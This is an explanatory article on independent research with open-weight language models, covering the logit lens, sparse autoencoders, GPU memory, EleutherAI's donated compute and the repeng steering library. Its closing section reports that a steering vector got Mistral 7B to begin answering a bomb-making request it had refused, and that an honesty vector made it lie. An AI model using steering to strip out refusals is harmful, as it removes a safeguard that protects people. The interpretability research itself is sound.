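# Independent research on open-weight AI models and the donated compute behind it

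## What a researcher needs to study an open-weight model

Independent research on open-weight AI models is the study of language models by people outside the large AI laboratories. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model using its published parameters (or weights), the billions of numbers that training adjusts, whether or not its makers publish the training data and code. After loading the parameters onto a graphics processor, or GPU, a researcher can feed in text and record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce the next word. The researcher can also change some of the activations to see how the output changes.

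Independent researchers do not work at a large AI laboratory and usually do not hold a university post, though the line between them and academics is not sharp. They include hobbyists with a gaming PC, programmers with a day job elsewhere, students, and volunteers in loosely organised groups. Some pay for their own hardware. Others rely on compute sponsorship, which is GPU time or credits that a cloud company, foundation or public body donates.

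*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, can detect changes to its own activations. Five people wrote the paper, four at Harvard College and one at the University of Chicago. Their method required only public weights, some code and a GPU, so people outside a university could use it too.

### Three kinds of access

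What a researcher can do with a model depends first on what its owner has released. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an API, which sends text to the company's server and returns text. Some APIs also return the probabilities of a few likely next tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), but the model's activations stay on the company's machines.

In May 2024 Anthropic located the pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge inside its Claude 3 Sonnet model, amplified it, and let the public chat with the result, called Golden Gate Claude. The blogger Simon Willison reports in *8 posts tagged “interpretability”* that he asked it for a pretzel recipe and got one that included bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater. Anthropic withdrew the model about 24 hours after releasing it. Nobody outside Anthropic could amplify a different pattern, try half the strength,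 or repeat the experiment a week later.

An open-weight release removes that obstacle because the researcher runs the computation and can stop it at any point. But the release doesn't include the model's training history. Alibaba, for instance, released Qwen 3 32B without its base model, the version that exists before training for chat and reasoning.

Researchers who need to know how a model was trained can use a fully open model, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) defines as one whose training data, code and weights are all public. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, of November 2025, presents one such family at 7 and 32 billion parameters and names Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus as others. Most open-weight models are released without the training data and code, as Willison (2025) points out in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*. The technical report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues,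 2025) lists what was released with the weights: the exact text used in training, the larger pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens it was drawn from, the training logs, and all the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, let researchers study when a model acquired a given property. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares a model's activations with brain recordings as training proceeds. Its main experiments use ten checkpoints of the earlier OLMo 2 7B, from 1 billion training tokens to about 4 trillion, because its authors knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 42 checkpoints of Olmo 3 and 27 of Pythia, an older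 open family, starting from step 0.

Public training data also lets researchers check whether it contained the test questions. If it did, further training by reinforcement learning can raise a model's maths score even when the rewards are spurious, as Ettinger and colleagues warn. Olmo 3's training data is public, so a sceptic can search it. Reading and editing activations requires only the weights.

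### Layers, the residual stream and logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer is a stack of layers. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient small case. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The largest version turns each token of the input into a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes that vector through 48 layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it:

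hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector entering layer l, and Fₗ is the function that layer has learned. Each token has its own running vector h, called the residual stream. Larger models have more layers and longer vectors. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 64 layers for Qwen2.5-32B and 80 for Llama 3.1 70B.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials, so a token whose logit is d higher than another's is eᵈ times as probable.

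Logits contain more information than the text does. Hahami and colleagues asked their model yes-or-no questions and subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES. In their detection task, the difference was −3.96 before they edited anything, so NO was about 52 times as probable as YES. An edit that raised the difference by three would still leave NO as the likelier answer, and someone who saw only the most probable reply would conclude that the edit had no effect.

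The edit takes very little code. The researcher attaches a hook to a layer. A hook is a small function that the software runs each time the layer finishes. It replaces the layer's output H with H + αv, where v is a steering vector and α sets the strength. A steering vector is a direction associated with some concept, and Hahami and colleagues computed theirs by contrasting activations on different texts. The remaining layers then run on the altered output. This happens in GPU memory during the computation, so only whoever runs the model can do it. Ordinary text APIs don't offer hooks, though a company could in principle provide them through an API.

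### The KV cache

A layer has two main parts. One processes each token's vector separately. The other, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Every layer computes a key and a value for each token, then compares later tokens with the keys to determine how much of each value to use. Earlier tokens do not change as the model generates more text, so the software stores their keys and values in the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

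The cache is also useful for editing experiments because it preserves the effects of an edit. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 20 while the model processes one sentence, every layer above 20 computes altered keys and values for that sentence, and these stay in the cache after the researcher removes the hook. The model can then answer a question without further editing while still attending to the altered keys and values. Hahami and colleagues use the cache this way to confine an injection to chosen tokens.

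### The logit lens

The best-known tool for examining a model's intermediate layers comes from *interpreting GPT*, a post that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published on the LessWrong forum in 2020. A teaching chapter from the Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, credits the post with the first attempt to interpret the inner workings of a GPT-like model.

The idea is to treat a middle layer as if it were the last. Its vector has the same length as the final one, so the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W work on it too:

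LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ) · W

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation (models usually add a learned rescaling). *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens formula as, in effect, setting to zero everything the later layers would have added.

A toy model with two numbers in its residual stream and three tokens in its vocabulary is enough to show how this works. The columns of W are (2, 0) for "million", (1, 1) for "billion" and (0, 1) for a comma.

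- At a middle layer h = (3, 1). The mean is 2 and the standard deviation 1, so LayerNorm gives (1, −1). The logits are 2 for "million", 0 for "billion" and −1 for the comma, or 84%, 11% and 4%.
- The remaining layers add (−2, 4), which makes h = (1, 5). LayerNorm gives (−1, 1), the logits become −2, 0 and 1, and the comma wins with 71%.

GPT-2 did much the same on real text. *interpreting GPT* runs the lens over the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", where the correct next word is "billion", the intermediate layers predict "million" and the last ones predict a comma. After "an aut", the lens shows "oreceptor" first and "oregressive" later. Early layers often produce nonsense, later ones produce words of the right grammatical kind, and good candidates then appear, often well before the last layer. But in a sentence that should repeat the word "plasma", the word appears only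 in the very last layers.

A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same function, but the lens would then produce meaningless output. According to the post, the lens works because layers add small corrections to a shared stream, which tends to keep the coordinates the same from layer to layer.

In some models the coordinates do shift between layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M its top prediction is often just the input token. It also favors certain tokens regardless of the text. They measured this bias at 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared. Their tuned lens corrects for these problems by training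 a matrix A and an offset b for each layer and applying the logit lens to A·hₗ + b. A plain logit lens reading is therefore informative when it makes sense, but when it doesn't, the layer may only be using different coordinates.

### Sparse autoencoders

The logit lens can only express activations as candidate next tokens, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find other information in them. It is a small network that expands an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature values f, then approximately reconstructs h from that list. In the simplest version, f = max(0, E·h + b) and the reconstruction is D·f + c, with E, D, b and c learned. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the sum of the feature values, and the second penalty keeps all but a few features inactive on any given token. Each column of D is a direction in the residual stream, which a researcher interprets by reading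 the texts that activate the corresponding feature.

Single neurons make poor units of analysis. Anthropic argued in 2023 that combinations of neurons, called features, work better, and extracted them from small transformers. By mid-2024 it had extracted millions from Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had extracted 16 million from GPT-4. Not all of them make sense. Willison found a GPT-4 feature that seemed to combine divine approval, advice to tell a doctor which medicines you take, and reports sent to the Admiralty. OpenAI's public viewer, whose note he also quoted, offered 65,536 of the GPT-4 features and showed their activity on a public text collection instead of the internal training data.

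With an open-weight model, anyone can train an autoencoder on any layer, but storing the layer's outputs quickly becomes a problem. One layer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model produces 5,120 numbers per token, or about 10 kilobytes at two bytes each, so a billion tokens take up about 10 terabytes. Many people would rather download an autoencoder someone else has trained.

### Will it fit on the card?

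The model must first fit in GPU memory. Its weights take up the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* says that this comes to 4 GB per billion parameters in 32-bit format, and that developers now mostly train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that needs half as much. Quantisation reduces the memory further by rounding the weights to fewer bits.

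| Parameters | 16 bits (2 bytes) | 8 bits (1 byte) | 4 bits (½ byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |

A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 GB, and the A100 data-centre card has 40 or 80, according to indepth.dev's *GPU memory, precision, and multi-GPU inference*. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore runs on the gaming card unrounded. A 32-billion one needs rounding to 4 bits there but fits an 80 GB card at 16 bits. A 70-billion model at 16 bits needs two of the 80 GB cards, and at 4 bits it needs two gaming cards or one large one. (Published figures differ a little. Hugging Face's *Optimizing inference* has 128 GB for a 70-billion model at half precision, and most of the gap from 140 is a matter of units, since 140 billion bytes is about 130 GiB.)

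The figures in the table are minimums, because four-bit formats also store scaling factors. If each block of 128 weights shares a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit offset, each weight takes about 4.16 bits, and 32 billion parameters take 16.6 GB. Rounding the weights also changes the activations slightly, which matters more to someone who measures them than to someone who only chats with the model.

The cache also takes up memory. For each token, it stores 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size numbers, where the 2 stands for keys and values. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) gives 131,072 for Qwen3-32B (2 × 64 × 8 × 128), and the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) lists the same three dimensions for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. At two bytes each, that is about 262 kilobytes per token, or 2.1 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens. The 16-bit weights leave 16 GB on an 80 GB card, enough for at most seven such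 texts at once. Even that is optimistic. Raschka warns in *LLM Memory Calculator* that weights and cache leave out activations, temporary buffers and other working memory, so their sum cannot show whether a model fits.

Almost no one has the hardware to run the largest open models. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB at 16 bits, which takes eleven 80 GB GPUs for the weights alone. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) found that most interpretability research used models far behind the best open ones, and attributed this to engineering difficulty as well as hardware.

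### Running a model and training one

Apart from the tuned lens and the autoencoders, every experiment described so far is inference-only, meaning that it runs text through the model without changing the weights. Full training stores more for each parameter, as Raschka explains: a gradient (which way to adjust it) and the optimiser's running statistics. *How much memory do we need for LLM?* (2024) puts the gradient at 4 bytes per parameter and the statistics at 8 bytes for the common Adam optimiser. Adding 2 bytes for the weight itself gives 14 bytes per parameter, so a 32-billion-parameter model that needs 64 GB to run needs about 448 GB to train in full.

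The difference in computing time is far larger. Ettinger and colleagues report that the original Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 cards. That is about 1.4 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one card used for one hour), or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining alone covered 5.5 trillion tokens.

One of the larger experiments by Hahami and colleagues took 36,000 passes through Llama 3.1 8B. If each prompt was about 100 tokens long, that is 3.6 million tokens. Olmo 3 7B, a model of similar size, trained at 7,700 tokens per second per GPU, and at that rate one GPU would process them all in about eight minutes. Short prompts and hooks leave a GPU partly idle, so the experiment probably took longer, but even a run twenty times slower would finish in under three hours.

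Training a small probe on a frozen model takes an intermediate amount of compute. Belrose and colleagues trained their tuned lenses for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. That is about 66 million tokens in total, roughly 1/84,000 of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B.

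## EleutherAI: a volunteer group that trained models on donated hardware

Few independent researchers can pay to train a language model from scratch. EleutherAI, which began in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, used hardware donated by Google, CoreWeave and Stability AI. By 2023, its members had trained and published models of up to 20 billion parameters.

EleutherAI began as a response to GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in 2020 without releasing the weights. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the group's server for people who wanted to build a public equivalent. In *EleutherAI* (2022), Phang, Bradley and colleagues describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group had no formal membership. Someone with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone, recruited volunteers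 in the public channels if the results looked promising, and then asked for a share of the group's compute.

EleutherAI's compute first came from Google. Leahy had worked on a GPT-2 project and still had access to TPUs, Google's AI chips, through the TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers free time on them. "We didn't actually expect to get very far," EleutherAI recalls in its first-year retrospective. To train models of the size they wanted on TPUs, the members had to write their code in Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure Google library that they found miserable to work with. They trained two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They thought of these as practice and left the weights on a hard drive for months before publishing them in March 2021.

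They also had to assemble their own training text, because OpenAI had not released the text it used for GPT-3. On January 1, 2021, they published a paper on the Pile, an 800 GB collection of mostly English text. They trained all the models below on it.

### GPT-J and the spare TPUs

EleutherAI trained GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model released in June 2021, while waiting for GPUs to train a larger one. CoreWeave, a cloud company, had promised the group enough GPUs for a model the size of GPT-3, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed them. The TPUs were available in the meantime, so Ben Wang and others wrote a new, simpler codebase for them in JAX, another Google library, and used it to train GPT-J. Wang announced that the model did about as well on standard tasks as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

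EleutherAI's retrospective does not state how many TPU-hours Google donated or whether Google attached any conditions. The visible benefits to Google were thanks in Phang and colleagues' acknowledgements and a free public codebase for training language models on its chips.

### GPT-NeoX-20B and the deal with CoreWeave

The CoreWeave agreement is much better documented, because Stella Biderman, who later became the group's director, posted its terms to the whole server in January 2021. CoreWeave would supply the GPUs. In exchange, EleutherAI would thank the company very loudly, publish the weights, and distil the model, which meant training a smaller model to imitate the large one so that more people could afford to run it. Neither side would pay the other. Biderman added that the group had already planned to publish the weights and distil the model, and that CoreWeave liked the idea of breaking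 Microsoft's monopoly.

CoreWeave finished building a cluster for the project in the second half of 2021. The volunteers needed two weeks to get their software working on its network, then started the run without having planned where to store the checkpoints. EleutherAI admits in its second retrospective that the volunteers meant to move old checkpoints to other storage by hand but forgot more than once, crashing the run each time.

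CoreWeave donated an estimated $360,000 worth of computing for GPT-NeoX-20B, at the rate of $2 per GPU-hour used earlier for Olmo 3. According to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, EleutherAI trained the model on twelve Supermicro servers. Each server of that type holds eight Nvidia A100 cards, for a total of 96. Users of the 4chan forum had spotted the run by early November 2021, and EleutherAI stopped it in late January 2022, so it lasted about eleven weeks. That is roughly 180,000 GPU-hours, including time lost to crashes. The computing needed for training grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so if GPT-J was trained on about one pass through the Pile, it needed around a quarter as much as GPT-NeoX-20B.

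CoreWeave's donation gave it a week's head start in offering access to the model. When EleutherAI announced the model in February 2022, it said the weights would follow a week later and directed readers who wanted to try it sooner to goose.ai, a new service on which CoreWeave and a partner company, Anlatan, were already hosting it. After that week, anyone could have offered a similar service, because the weights were public under a permissive licence.

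EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion parameters. It was the largest dense model of its kind with public weights that Black, Biderman and colleagues knew of when they wrote *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022). A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. The group had set out to build a model about nine times as large. By mid-2021 its code could already handle 175 billion parameters, and the group lacked only the hardware.

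Donors affected the size of the models, the release dates and the programming language. There is less evidence that they affected the subject of the research. Two of CoreWeave's three conditions were things the volunteers already wanted to do, and the third cost nothing. But the group wanted to make large public models and CoreWeave wanted to host one, so this case can't show what would have happened if their interests had conflicted.

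The group also learned from this work how much comparisons between models depend on the scoring method. MMLU, a common test, has multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D, and the usual method checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability. When the members compared the probabilities of the full answers instead, scores rose by about as much as they would if a model grew from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters. The group had already written the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a public toolkit for running such tests consistently, and other groups adopted it.

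EleutherAI offered GPT-NeoX-20B's intermediate checkpoints to anyone who asked, but had received no serious requests by the time of its second retrospective. Having to ask may have put people off, or the checkpoints of a single model may not have been very useful with nothing to compare them to.

### How Pythia is built

Pythia is a set of models that EleutherAI designed for studying training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) thank Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for all the training compute and CoreWeave for some of the compute used in evaluation. They mention no conditions on this support. One author, Shivanshu Purohit, lists Stability AI among his affiliations, so the donor was not entirely independent of the project. The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone, including Stability AI, to use the models commercially.

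The suite has eight sizes:

| Model | Layers | Numbers per token in the residual stream | Weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 0.14 GB |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 0.32 GB |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.82 GB |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 2 GB |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 2.8 GB |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 5.6 GB |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 13.8 GB |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 24 GB |

All but the largest size fit comfortably on a 24 GB gaming graphics card. The group trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed, for 16 models in all. The deduplicated copy has only 207 billion tokens, so training covered it about one and a half times.

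Models trained on the same copy of the text were given the same tokens in the same order. Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and each run had 143,000 steps, or just under 300 billion tokens. The group saved the weights before the first step, after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then after every thousandth step, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model. The early checkpoints are closer together because a model changes fastest at the start of training. At two bytes per parameter, the whole collection takes up about 15 terabytes.

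EleutherAI also published a tool that rebuilds the exact contents of every training batch. Given the checkpoint from step 65,000, a researcher can list all the text the model had been trained on by then and all the text it had not. If a behaviour is missing at step 64,000 and present at step 65,000, the researcher can look up the two billion tokens in between and check whether the smaller models show the same change. All the models were trained on the same tokens at each step, so the text can't explain a difference between two models at the same step.

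Earlier families lacked at least one of these properties. Biderman and colleagues counted the checkpoints available for every model in a family and found 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for Meta's OPT. OpenAI had not published GPT-3's weights or data.

Some design choices put research ahead of performance. The models use separate matrices for turning tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, because earlier work on the tuned lens had suggested that this makes a model easier to interpret. Models of all sizes use the same large batch size, although researchers had generally believed that small models train badly with large batches. EleutherAI saw no such problem, and the large batches let it spread small models over more GPUs. The 70M model ran on 32 GPUs, where the batch size used for GPT-3 would have limited it to four. This matters to a group with a donated cluster, since a run on eight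 times as many GPUs finishes in about an eighth of the time.

GPT-NeoX-20B gives a rough estimate of Pythia's GPU-hours, because both projects used A100 cards. Parameters times tokens, summed over Pythia's 16 models, come to about 1.9 times the figure for GPT-NeoX-20B, or roughly 330,000 GPU-hours. The true number is probably lower, because Pythia used a faster way of computing attention. The whole suite took less than a quarter of the GPU-hours that Olmo 3 Think 32B needed, and ran on older cards.

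### When word counts start to matter

Earlier studies had found that language models answer more accurately about things that occur often in their training text. Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to find out when in training this link appears, which earlier researchers could not tell because they could only test finished models or models with few checkpoints.

The researchers gave the models trained on deduplicated data two kinds of task. In the first, the model had to add or multiply two numbers, the first from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. For each first number, they averaged the model's accuracy over all the second numbers and counted how often that first number had occurred in the text the checkpoint had been trained on. The second task used general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The prompt contained four solved examples, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched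 exactly. For this task, they counted how often all the key names in a question and its answer had appeared in the same stretch of training text.

Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to show a correlation between accuracy and frequency after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, while smaller models mostly never did. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common tenth of the numbers and the rarest tenth kept widening as training went on.

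The paper calls this correlation an emergent property of larger models. But models under a billion parameters got almost nothing right, even with 16 solved examples in the prompt, and a model that fails on common and rare numbers alike cannot show a correlation with frequency, whatever it has learned from the text. The result therefore shows the size at which models become accurate enough for the correlation to appear, and smaller models could already depend on frequency. Frequency is also correlated with other properties of a number, such as how simple it is.

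The shared data order allowed a cleaner test of whether models memorise late training text better than early text. The researchers gave the models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether they reproduced the next 32 exactly. The memorised sequences were spread evenly over the whole run, although several of the authors had expected more of them near the end. The number per batch closely fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern of events that happen at random at a constant average rate. Moving text to the beginning or end of training therefore doesn't make a model less likely to memorise it, though putting it early gives the developer time to notice the problem and stop.

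Checkpoints also let researchers repeat part of training with one thing changed. For four of the sizes, the team repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training on the same text, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. On WinoBias, a test of whether a model links occupations to a stereotypical gender, stereotyped answers became less frequent at every size, and the 6.9B model came to favor answers that went against the stereotype. This is stronger evidence than the correlation with frequency, because the team changed only the pronouns. Results on a second bias test were noisier, and the team could not say whether the noise came from the models or from the test.

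Outsiders have since used the suite for questions its makers didn't ask. The study of language acquisition mentioned earlier is one example.

### From chat server to institute

By the time Pythia was under way, EleutherAI had nearly failed as a volunteer group. Phang and colleagues describe members who started with enthusiasm and then drifted off, delivered late or didn't deliver. After the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, several leaders left for paid jobs. Leahy founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, and Gao and Wang joined OpenAI. Most of the members with experience in image generation went to Stability AI, a company that supported the group. EleutherAI writes that in mid-2022 it sometimes wondered whether the group was finished.

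Biderman concluded that a group could not keep people if it taught them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asked them to work for free. She spent that summer planning a non-profit, moved new projects, including Pythia, back into the public channels, and helped core contributors find funding for part-time work. Stability AI provided what EleutherAI calls critical support. In March 2023 the group announced the new institute in *The View from 30,000 Feet*. Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Purohit would run it, and donations and grants would fund it. Twenty researchers could now work there full time, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*.

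EleutherAI's purpose also changed. In February 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model. By the end of that year it was tied for sixth, and the largest was the size of GPT-3. Because other organisations were now releasing big models, EleutherAI could turn to studying them. The tuned lens came out of this period. Its lead author, Nora Belrose, took up a half-finished idea from the server and credits EleutherAI's compute and volunteers for work she "definitely couldn't have done otherwise".

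### EleutherAI in 2025 and 2026

EleutherAI reports on its website that it now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. It still works mainly through the public Discord server. One of its research areas, "Interpretability Over Time", continues the work begun with Pythia.

Training data has become a larger part of EleutherAI's work. The Pile contains copyrighted material, including subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos, and people whose work is in it have objected. In June 2025 EleutherAI released the Common Pile, a replacement made only of text whose licences permit such use. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by EleutherAI and collaborators, tested removing dangerous knowledge from the text before training. The usual safeguards are training a finished model to refuse requests and screening what users type, and both do little once people can download the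 weights and alter them.

The group also trains newcomers. In August 2025 it ran the Summer of Open AI Research, a mentored research programme with no budget, and it was organising a second edition in May 2026.

Who pays for EleutherAI's computing is less clear than it was in 2021. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) lists the foundations Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network and the companies Hugging Face and Stability AI as backers of the institute, but does not distinguish gifts of money from gifts of computing time. LittleSis, a public database of ties between organisations, lists an undated grant of supercomputer time from the US Department of Energy. EleutherAI's home page names no compute donor and has no equivalent of Biderman's 2021 post about the terms with CoreWeave.

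EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million in early 2025. At $2 per GPU-hour, training Olmo 3 Think 32B alone would have cost nearly that much. Biderman told the Chronicle that a prominent venture capitalist had offered to raise $100 million if the institute gave up its charitable status, and that she declined. She also said that EleutherAI no longer tries to build the largest open models because others do that with far bigger budgets.

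Some other developers now publish what researchers need to study training, including the makers of the fully open Olmo 3, Marin and Apertus. Kyle O'Brien, one of Pythia's authors, singles out the release papers of Ai2, EleutherAI, Marin and Nvidia as especially interesting for safety researchers. Olmo 3 is the better choice for questions about modern training, since it was trained on trillions of tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion, and was then trained for reasoning. But Pythia comes in eight sizes, while Olmo 3 comes in two, the smaller with 7 billion parameters. Pythia is therefore still more useful for studying how a behaviour depends on model size when the training text and its order are held fixed.

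## A steering library maintained by one person

EleutherAI needed hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours to train Pythia, but making a steering vector for a trained model takes about a minute on one GPU. Since early 2024, the Python library repeng has reduced the code needed to a short script. Its author, Theia Vogel, introduced it in *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* on a personal website, vgel.me.

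The method is older than the library. In May 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2, by adding a vector, the difference between its activations on two short prompts. They called this activation addition. In October 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere, published *Representation Engineering*, which used such vectors to read a model's internal state (whether it is lying, for instance) as well as to change it. They also released their code, and Vogel (2024) notes that some of *repeng* derives from it. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field that has grown up since. Its methods change a model's internal representations directly, whereas prompting changes the input and fine-tuning changes the weights.

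### From paired prompts to a vector

repeng starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For a vector about honesty, Vogel asked the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other half of each pair an untruthful one. Both halves then continue with the same opening of a sentence, such as "The Earth". Vogel reused about 300 simple facts from Zou and colleagues and cut each one off at every possible length, always leaving at least five tokens for the model to complete, so a short list of facts gave a much longer list of pairs.

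The library runs all the prompts through the model and, at each layer, keeps the residual stream vector only for the last token, where the model is about to continue the sentence. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) later supported that choice. It tested three models on four families of tasks, holding the edit fixed and varying only the activations used to build the vector. The strongest vectors came from positions where the model was about to produce the behaviour. Whether the behaviour already appeared in the text mattered less.

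For each pair i, the library subtracts one vector from the other:

dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

Most of what the two prompts share, such as the subject of the sentence, cancels out. The next step is to combine the differences dᵢ into a single direction v for each layer. The simplest way is to average them, but Vogel used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of (dᵢ · v)².

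The library steers a model by applying the edit introduced earlier, h′ = h + αv, while the model generates text. A negative strength α pushes the model towards the untruthful half of the pairs. Vogel's example applies the edit at every token, in 13 of the 32 layers of Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI.

### A toy example

Suppose that the residual stream has only two numbers. The first tracks mood, and the second tracks how strongly the sentence calls for the word "the". Three pairs of happy and sad prompts give these activations:

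- (3, 1) and (1, 1)
- (4, 3) and (2, 3)
- (2, 2) and (0, 2)

Every difference is (2, 0), so averaging and PCA give the same direction, and scaling it to length one gives v = (1, 0).

Now the model processes a new text and arrives at h = (−0.5, 2). Let the unembedding columns be (1, 0) for "great", (−1, 0) for "terrible" and (0, 1) for "the", and leave out the normalisation. The logits at four strengths are:

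| α | h′ | "great" | "terrible" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−2.5, 2) | −2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0 | (−0.5, 2) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | (1.5, 2) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | (9.5, 2) | 9.5 | −9.5 | 2 |

Without steering, "terrible" is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as "great". At α = 2, "great" is e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as "terrible", but "the" is still the most probable word, so the sentence stays grammatical. At α = 10, "great" is about 1,800 times as probable as "the", and the model would print "great" at every position in the sentence. In a real model, normalisation stops the logits from growing without limit, but a large αv then makes up nearly all of the normalised vector, so the result is much the same.

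Badly matched prompts cause a different problem. Suppose the happy prompt in the third pair breaks off just before a "the" and the sad one doesn't, so the activations are (2, 8) and (0, 2). The third difference becomes (2, 6). The average is now (2, 2), which pushes towards "the" as hard as towards happiness. PCA does worse here, with a direction of about (0.38, 0.92), because it squares the differences and one large mismatch outweighs two clean pairs. (Many PCA routines also subtract the average first. This calculation doesn't, so that the shift all the pairs share still counts.)

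Vogel tried to avoid such mismatches through wording. The opposite of "high on psychedelic drugs" in the post is "sober from psychedelic drugs", because plain "sober" would have mixed the idea of alcohol into the vector. But a vector meant to make Mistral self-aware still came out mixed with human emotion, and the steered model called itself a system for understanding people's feelings.

### What repeng added

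repeng's main contribution was convenience. A user wraps the model in one line, trains a vector in another, and then sets its strength with a single number. The speed comes mostly from the method, which needs only forward passes through the model and a small calculation for each layer. repeng's package page, *representation engineering / control vectors*, advertises a vector in under sixty seconds. The log on vgel.me shows 68, which would cost about four cents at $2 per GPU-hour. Mistral 7B takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits, so a gaming card is enough.

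The post also showed what an adjustable strength is good for. Vogel asked Mistral what it would tell its boss after a late party had made it late for work, and varied only the strength of the honesty vector:

- At −0.3 the model apologised and mentioned a "social gathering", which is a tidied-up version of the truth.
- At −1.5 it claimed that the party had been a work event.
- At −2 it claimed that the sky was green and that it had gone out on the moon.
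- At 3 it repeated that a global pandemic had caused a global pandemic.

An ordinary prompt telling the model to be untruthful produced a lie much like the one at −1.5. But it would be hard to word a prompt to get a lie exactly a fifth as strong. Vogel picked these single outputs to illustrate a blog post, so they are weak evidence of how often steering works.

A result that was harder to explain came when Vogel asked the model whether someone who wants to know how to avoid prison has honest intentions. The model answered yes with the honesty vector added and no with it subtracted, though Vogel hadn't asked it to lie or tell the truth. The vector seems to represent something closer to the general idea of honesty than an instruction to be honest, so a researcher can't assume that a vector does only what its name suggests.

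Steering can also undo safety training. A happiness vector at a strength of 1.4 made Mistral start answering a request for bomb-making instructions that it otherwise refused. Anyone who can download the weights can do this, though Vogel points out that Mistral had little safety training and that it could be bypassed in other ways.

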